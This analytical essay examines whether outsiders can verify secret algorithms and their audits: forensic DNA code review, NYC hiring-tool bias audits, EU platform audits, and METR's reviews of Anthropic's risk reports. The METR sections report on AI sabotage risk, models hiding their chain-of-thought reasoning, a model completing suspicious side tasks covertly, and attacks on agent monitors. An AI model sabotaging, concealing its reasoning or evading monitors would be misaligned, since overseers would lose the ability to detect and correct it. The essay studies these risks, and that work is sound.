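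Cybergenetics offered an inspection on strict terms. Adams could read the code on a computer the company supplied, at a time and place of its choosing, under supervision and video recording. He could not run the code, and he could take only handwritten notes, which he would have to surrender. Any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty. The company later let him keep his notes, but the prosecution wanted the defence to carry $3 million of liability insurance.

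Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, said at least ten other groups had developed similar software and would find the code valuable. He also thought Pickett did not need the code. The company had supplied more than 30 validation studies and publications and allowed outsiders to test TrueAllele online. The program had about 170,000 lines, and Perlin estimated that reading them at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

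The New Jersey Appellate Division took that estimate as proof that a pen-and-paper inspection would be inadequate. In February 2021 it ordered access to the source code and related records, including bug reports and change logs, under a protective order. A defendant must first show a particular need for the material. The trial judge then considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court could protect the company's secrets, and anything else unique to the case.

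Eighteen courts had refused independent review of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges were not persuaded by those decisions, because the courts had relied heavily on Perlin's testimony, validation studies and one another's rulings. Perlin had written or co-written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and advised on the seventh. None of the studies had examined whether the code correctly implemented the method.

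The appeal judges also found the company's terms unusually harsh. The model protective order of a federal court in northern California, which hears some of the world's most valuable patent disputes, has no automatic financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code. Pickett's lawyers had proposed excluding anyone with a commercial interest in competing software and exposing violators to civil and criminal sanctions. The judges considered these terms reasonable but left the details to the trial judge.

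Even after a company agrees to a review, the form of access can affect how useful the review is. Defence teams in two TrueAllele cases first got a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. The Next Web (2021) reported that they later won a copy they could run and test.

### Wexler's case against a privilege

Many American states give the owner of a trade secret a privilege, or legal right, to withhold it even from a court. New Jersey's version does not apply if it would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". State courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have cited such a privilege when refusing to give defendants forensic source code, according to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*.

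In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. She argues that it harms defendants and lacks the historical roots that judges assume. She also considers it unnecessary, since a court can order disclosure and forbid the recipient to use the information outside the case. Finally, she objects that the privilege protects owners more than trade secret law does, because that law lets even rivals reverse-engineer a product, while the privilege withholds the secret from a defendant who has no interest in competing.

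The company faces less risk than it would in a dispute between rivals. Excluding people who work for competitors reduces that risk but does not remove it, because few people have the skills for this work and an expert cannot forget one company's methods when examining another's. Adams, for example, had already reviewed FST and STRmix, a commercial competitor of TrueAllele.

A protective order also helps the current defendant more than anyone else. Johnson's lawyers could use everything Adams found, but people already convicted with FST evidence could not read it. Abolishing the trade secret privilege would not fix this if judges kept imposing the same protective order on every disclosure.

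### Testing the program or reading it

Developers' best reply is that validation studies, which run a program on samples of known composition, test it better than reading its code does. Elson asked the New Jersey judges to reconsider on this ground. She cited a 2020 article by John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, and colleagues, who knew of no documented case in which code review had found a coding error. They wrote that testing had revealed even the FST function, which reviewers then confirmed in the code. In 2016, an expert commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics, which included Buckleton, had advised that examining source code was not useful in legal settings because rigorous validation should reveal any errors.

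The reply has merit. The New Jersey judges acknowledged that testing had first revealed errors in STRmix, although elsewhere in their opinion they credited reviewers of the code. STRmix (2021) published a correction of what outside groups had told the judges about its program. Elson pointed out that Adams had not tried testing TrueAllele.

A validation study is evidence only about the version tested. FST changed after its main study, and Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, told the New Jersey judges that the TrueAllele version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited. Testing also covers only the samples that someone tries. It can show how often a program wrongly includes people whose DNA is absent, but not whether a reported likelihood ratio of 156 should have been 15.

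The reply does not justify withholding the program either, because independent testing requires a working copy, which New York's laboratory had also refused to provide. Matthews and colleagues needed both code review and testing. They read the code to find which function to switch off and ran tests to measure how much difference it made.

### A credit score in Vienna

European judges have weighed a similar claim of secrecy. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. When she sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good.

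A Vienna court appointed an expert to help it decide what the company must disclose. The expert asked for the personal data behind the score, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the company should also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answers.

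The case then went to the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in CK's position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complex formula does not meet that standard, but it may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

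The ruling takes the final decision about secrecy away from the company. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list or set out a method for checking whether an explanation is true. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult the authority or court.

### What a judge can verify

A judge can check whether the information meets the legal test for a trade secret and whether a defendant has asked for something specific. A judge can also spot a contradiction without examining the algorithm, as the Vienna court did when it saw that a very good credit rating was inconsistent with a refusal over €10 a month.

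A judge cannot tell by reading 170,000 lines of code whether the program does what a scientific paper describes, so the judge must rely on an expert's honesty and judgment, as readers of an audit rely on the auditor's. An expert for the defence has a reason to search hard for faults and also to exaggerate them, though the prosecution can expose exaggeration in cross-examination. A court-appointed expert has less reason to search hard or to exaggerate.

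The judge also has to establish that the company delivered the version of the software that produced the evidence. An expert with a working copy can run the original data through it and check whether it gives roughly the reported result, which a read-only inspection does not allow.

Judges control what the expert may say after reviewing the code. A protective order could keep the code secret but allow the expert to describe any faults in it. Adams could then have told other defence lawyers that FST ignored loci above a 97% threshold, which would have been of very little use to a competitor. A contract between an AI company and its evaluator could make the same distinction.

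## Audits that must be published: hiring tools in New York City and large platforms in the EU

A legislature can require every company of a certain kind to undergo an audit and publish the result, whereas judges decide on secrecy case by case. New York City imposed such a requirement in 2021 for software that screens job applicants, and the European Union did so in 2022 for the largest online platforms. Both laws let companies keep much of the evidence private. In New York, though, redaction has been a smaller problem than who the law covers, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

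### Which hiring tools New York covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, so the law does not cover spam filters or spreadsheets.

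The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gave that phrase a narrow meaning. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. In an example from the department's *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, staff read résumés and pick ten applicants to interview, and software then removes those who are not a "good fit". That use requires an audit, but an employer that gave the same software's score no more weight than the staff's own ratings would not need one.

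An auditor counts as independent if they can exercise impartial judgment and had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit they may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The vendor may hire the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

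Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, but it can keep the full audit private. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rate at which the tool selected them or scored them highly, and a figure called the impact ratio. The groups are the categories of sex and race that employers already report to the federal government, and combinations of the two. The auditor does not have to test for bias by age or disability.

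### What an impact ratio leaves out

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose that 500 women and 500 men apply for jobs, and that a tool advances 120 of the women and 150 of the men. The selection rates are 24% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is

24% / 30% = 0.8

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and the ratio alone neither proves nor rules out discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

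Any reader can redo the division. The counts behind it are auditor-verifiable at best, and they may describe someone else's applicants. The rule lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The totals above could have come from two employers with very different records (the numbers are invented):

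| | Women advanced | Men advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 100 of 300 (33%) | 110 of 300 (37%) | 0.91 |
| Pooled | 120 of 500 (24%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.80 |

Employer A could lawfully post the pooled 0.80, and nobody reading its website would learn that its own ratio was 0.50.

For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Because data were pooled across employers, they often could not tell how much came from the employer that had posted the report. Some employers had posted reports with many identical results, apparently from the same underlying analysis.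 In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool.

Missing data can also change the ratio, which employers publish to two decimal places. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 100 people who did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and none advanced, the rate for women would be 120 out of 600, or 20%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 100 were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.22. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits, 83% of which reported missing information on race or sex for some applicants. For 70% of the ratios, the lower bound was below 0.8. They acknowledge that this extreme case is unlikely, but when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was still 28%.

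Readers can also learn little from the ratio about how a particular employer uses the tool. For tools that produce scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. Two groups can have equal shares above the median and very unequal shares in the top 5%, and an employer with many applicants may interview only the top 5%.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool identifies good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless for hiring. An auditor may use "test data" when there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, and the city has set no requirements for what test data should look like. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the resulting ratios did not measure anything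 about the tool.

### An absent audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, measured how many employers were publishing anything. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

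Eighteen employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about other jobs, such as warehouse work. The researchers also drew it from a pool that included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study, which probably raised the rate. But the count of notices may be too low, because students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

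Wright and colleagues explain that outsiders cannot tell whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law, because only the employer knows how much weight it gives a hiring tool's score. Such an employer may not use a tool covered by the law. It may use one but give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or believe that it does. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has decided not to publish. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

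An employer whose audit has a poor result has a reason not to publish it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately, so fines for a year of unlawful use would total at most about $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would be evidence for the plaintiff. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool.

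The published results are only partly consistent with selective publication. It would explain why Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the reports they collected. But in the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits, and a single audit can report more than 20 ratios. Still, many employers were evidently willing to publish some unfavourable numbers. The law gives outsiders no way to find out how many withheld worse ones.

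Wright and colleagues recommend defining coverage by what a tool does, regardless of how much weight employers say they give its score. They also want employers to file their audits in a common format in a public repository. Gerchick and colleagues propose a similar repository, partly because employers had posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, erasing the earlier results.

### The city reviewed employers that had published

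In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department that enforces the law. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law.

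The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They remain potential violations because the department declined to commit to investigating all of them. Still, the difference suggests that a published summary can expose a weak audit if a competent person reads it closely.

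The way the department chose the 32 companies is more troubling than the number. It took the names from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled. The review therefore put at risk employers that had posted imperfect audits but not those that had hidden unfavourable ones, which makes it safer not to publish.

It is unclear how far the department could have gone beyond those companies. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempts it. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised closer reviews of audits and demonstrations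 of the tools. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, the change most likely to reach employers that publish nothing.

### A negotiated audit of pymetrics

A voluntary audit of a hiring tool from the start-up Pymetrics, completed before New York passed its law, gave the auditors much better access. Pymetrics screened job applicants by having them play 12 short games based on psychological studies. For each client, it trained a model on the play of 50 to 100 of the client's best employees, and the model recommended applicants who played similarly. The company said it released a model only if every group's impact ratio was at least 0.8 in a test on a large reference set of past players.

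*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how four computer scientists at Northeastern University checked that claim in the summer of 2020. They asked whether the code carried out the test correctly, whether models used race or sex as an input, whether a client or an employee could get a biased model past the test, and whether the company's methods of cleaning data could distort the test's results. They agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine the yearly checks on models already in use or whether the games measured anything relevant to the job.

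Pymetrics gave the auditors its source code, internal manuals and the working files from seven client projects, five of which it had picked at random. For one project, it also gave them the full data. The auditors could run the code on a virtual machine that the company supplied, and they did not tell the company which tests they planned. To check that they had the right version of the code, they watched an employee train and release a real model. They still had to assume that the company was acting in good faith about what it showed them.

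Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the auditors delivered their findings only after all the money had been received. Under the contract, only the source code, data and manuals were secret. The auditors could publish anything else, including unfavourable results, after giving the company 30 days to fix a problem. The company could comment on drafts but could not change them. The auditors put the contract and the budget online, on a page called *Algorithm Audits*, so readers can check the terms.

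The auditors found that the code did what pymetrics said. When they fed it manipulated client data, no biased model passed the test. They also reported a weakness in the software, which did not stop employees from releasing untested models. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague, which the auditors thought reasonable. The code is still secret, but a reader who disagrees has enough information to say why.

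One obvious objection is that four pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper, which states that they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. The narrow scope is a more serious limitation. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring tools and the incentives behind them, and argued that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

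Later evidence shows how much the scope mattered. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 1,746 positions. The data run from December 2018 to December 2022, and about one position in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants, as Curry (2026) reported in *Stanford Study*. Bommasani and colleagues found that those positions attracted a disproportionate share of applications, including 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants.

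These results do not contradict the 2020 audit. The Northeastern team checked a test that pymetrics ran on its own reference group before releasing a model, whereas the later study measured what happened to real applicants. A model can pass at 0.8 on one set of people and fail on another. But a client who had read only that pymetrics had passed an independent audit could easily have missed this difference. Bana told HR Dive that the company had also published audits that combined all positions and appeared to show no measurable bias. Pooling positions can hide a bad ratio, just as pooling employers can.

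### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) largely avoids New York's problem with coverage. The European Commission designates which services need an audit: online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The list is public, so anyone can tell when a report is missing. The list had grown to 23 audited services by the 2024/2025 round, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

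Each service must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the service has met its duties under the Act, such as acting on reports of illegal content, labelling advertisements and explaining how its recommendations work. According to the European Ombudsman, the service must also assess the wider risks it creates once a year, including disinformation and harm to minors. The auditor must judge whether it did so properly.

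Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer questions orally or in writing. Platforms may not obstruct the audit. Auditors must keep what they learn confidential, but this duty may not prevent them from reporting as the Act requires.

The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as listed companies do with their financial auditors. The Act limits the resulting conflict of interest. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before the audit, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

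The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the platform has a month to adopt a report saying how it will carry them out or why it will not. An auditor who could not examine something must explain why, which helps readers distinguish gaps in the audit from areas where the auditor found no problem.

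### Who sees the unredacted report

The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. Article 42 lets the platform first remove information that it considers confidential or that could create significant security weaknesses in the service, undermine public security, or harm users. The platform does not need permission to do this, but it must send the complete report, with its reasons for each removal, to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is based.

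A platform can remove confidential information from the audit report it publishes under the EU's Digital Services Act, but a regulator sees what it removed and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. This arrangement works best against dishonest redactions, such as deleting an embarrassing finding and calling it confidential. It does less for a reader who wants to judge the evidence, because the Act does not require the platform to publish its reasons for redacting, and "confidential information" can cover more than trade secrets.

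The public version of Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) on its app store, Google Play, is labelled "Non-Confidential Version", as is Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), which covers its response to the audit. The audit report includes a statement by Google's managers on the store's compliance, in which they take responsibility for its processes and controls.

X (2025) published an 86-page report on its social network for the period from August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025. It contains a statement by X's management and the auditor's report. An appendix describes the specific tests the auditor performed, when it performed them and what it found, and the report summarizes the conclusions for each part of each article. Readers learn more from this than investors learn from a standard opinion on a company's accounts. A description of the tests also helps a reader estimate the auditor's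 detection rate.

Auditors of large platforms in the EU have been willing to give negative opinions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the reports on 21 platforms and two search engines and found that the duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions. These opinions are some evidence that auditors don't simply approve whatever their clients do, although a platform may prefer a negative opinion on a procedural duty to one on the risks its service creates. The comparison was possible only because all the reports are public and cover the same list of duties. New York's audits are much harder to compare. Gerchick and colleagues first had to find them and then convert them to a common format.

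Readers can check more of a DSA audit report for some duties than for others. Anyone with an account can see whether a platform labels its advertisements or offers a way to report illegal content. Checking whether moderators handled a sample of reports promptly and fairly requires the internal records available to the auditor. Even someone with the full audit file has to use judgment to decide whether a platform's plan for reducing disinformation is adequate.

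The Commission's own investigations provide another check. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over the design of its paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. X's auditor had to examine duties in these areas, and the audit report gives a separate conclusion for each part of an article, so readers can compare the two sets of findings. The re-checks of pollution readings in Gujarat were similar, but they were chosen at random, while the Commission investigates platforms it already suspects. Its findings can therefore expose a lenient auditor but cannot show how often auditors in general are right.

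## METR at Anthropic: published conclusions and redacted evidence

METR audits Anthropic by agreement, so their contracts determine what METR can see and publish. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR's access grew from draft documents and written answers to eleven weeks of work with internal data. Over the same period, Anthropic withheld more of the evidence from the public.

### A checklist and one interview

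In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage. It defined sabotage as actions, such as poisoning the training data of future models, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and it asked METR to review the argument.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received the unredacted draft on August 20. Anthropic also shared a critique by one of its own teams, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind its ruling that Opus 4 had not passed an autonomy threshold. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's conclusions would depend. METR asked, for example, whether any training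 would have hidden a dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic knew of any reason test results might be misleading. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had completed only one interview and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check. If, hypothetically, one in five knowledgeable employees would notice a false answer and mention it, one interview would have a 20% chance of catching it and five would have a 67% chance, assuming the employees' knowledge was independent.

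METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The evidence for this is weaker if training rewarded or penalized the content of the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), because the model may have learned to leave out whatever was penalized. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

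Anthropic made an honest mistake there and corrected it. A company that wanted to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer, and one interview would probably not have exposed the deception. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure of training computation that accounts for improvements in algorithms. Such a review can find errors and gaps in an argument, but it offers little protection against a developer determined to mislead.

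Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic would check for confidential information but not vet the conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. The exchange of drafts still affected what the public read. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR disclosed both counts. It agreed overall that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

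### METR's four tests for a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from its own report. METR considered four things:

- **Scope:** how much Anthropic had removed, and what kind of information it was.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
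- **Materiality:** whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The 2025 redactions were small. They covered technical details that METR thought would plausibly help competitors, such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Only two redacted details were material to METR's assessment: how much effective compute had grown, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR.

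METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied the same tests to a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages. It gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, and METR would also have cited operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought that Anthropic could safely have released some of the information in one of them.

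These tests did not cover a larger body of private evidence. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers changed METR's mind. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic did not explain why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. It dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause, and labelled the issue as resolved by private correspondence. Readers therefore know that Anthropic's explanation satisfied METR, but cannot judge the explanation themselves.

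Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6, when told to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, did so much better than earlier models. In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in Anthropic's report contained errors nobody had caught. METR published both reactions, so readers could adjust their own trust in the report.

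METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included any of these private answers in its public report. The four tests apply to passages that Anthropic wrote and then removed, but not to facts it never wrote down for the public. METR's overall judgment also relied on something anyone could observe, which was that the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR said it would otherwise have been less confident that the risk was very low.

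The gap grew in May, when METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI automating AI research. Anthropic put some of its evidence in a non-public supplement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from a staff survey about using the model. Because Anthropic had not removed this material from a public text, METR had no specific redactions to judge.

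METR (2026) nevertheless wrote publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the report. If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would not have learned that it found the report's argument inadequate.

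According to METR's *Updates* page, a member of its staff also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such a finding depends much less on Anthropic's word, because the tester can see whether an attack gets past a monitor.

Private evidence can also make an auditor more worried. In their October 2026 review of a different part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than it did from the public evidence alone.

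### Four companies and a silent exit

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against those companies. The process that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was designed to keep the companies from editing the report's conclusions.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, based on tests of its models and on non-public evidence. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR said the companies had no editorial control over the public report. It sent them a draft as a courtesy notice and did not need their approval to publish.

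METR also said that no company had redacted anything else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A reader who trusts METR's honesty can therefore treat the published evidence as most of what mattered, and look for the exceptions METR noted.

However, a company could leave the exercise without METR announcing it. This probably made recruitment easier, since companies could join without first committing to publication. It also means that readers do not know whether the four named companies were the only participants. Unannounced exits would not make METR's findings about those four less reliable, but they would matter to anyone using the report to judge the whole industry, because a company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to leave.

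### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI was making its own research significantly faster. The company added that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR had also read the private version, which Brinsa (2026) compared with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had accelerated its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's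 leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was a defensible summary of Anthropic's central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company suspected that even this figure was too high. But a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3, and the statement left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the true figure was above or below 2. The omission probably protected no trade secret, because competitors who already knew that the figure was below 2 would have gained very little from learning that it was close.

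The public statement would have passed a check for literal truth. METR could see that it was misleading only because it could compare it with the private wording. Anthropic could have redacted any non-public information from METR's review, but it evidently let METR publish this comparison and criticize how the company had informed the public.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's reviews of the risk reports started from a case written by Anthropic, but for the November 2026 assessment, METR gathered much of the evidence itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

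METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on headcount, AI usage and training compute. Its list of sources, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

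METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. According to its *Updates* page, METR had also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it did not need an audit fee. However, it needed Anthropic's permission to come back, which could make an auditor more cautious even without a fee.

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this view. METR called the conclusion highly uncertain.

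The published calculation behind it uses an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (rise in AECI per year since October 2025) / (rise in AECI per year before it)

A result of 1.9 means that the models gained almost as much in one year as they would have gained in two years at the old pace. Bot Mutiny gives these figures from the assessment:

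| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | around 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may reflect Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or its models being less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of method, and at the low end of the range Anthropic had hardly accelerated.

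Readers can check only part of the evidence for acceleration. They can test released models and plot their scores, but much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9. An outsider therefore has to trust Anthropic's scores for those models and METR's examination of them.

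Someone who accepted the published AECI scores but ignored all the redacted evidence could reach nearly the same estimate of the pace as METR, with similar uncertainty. The redacted evidence probably matters more to METR's views on what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. A company can also make faster progress by hiring more researchers or buying more compute. Separating these causes requires knowing how each one changed, which takes the kind of internal data that METR had and the public lacks.

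### What Anthropic removed

METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them.

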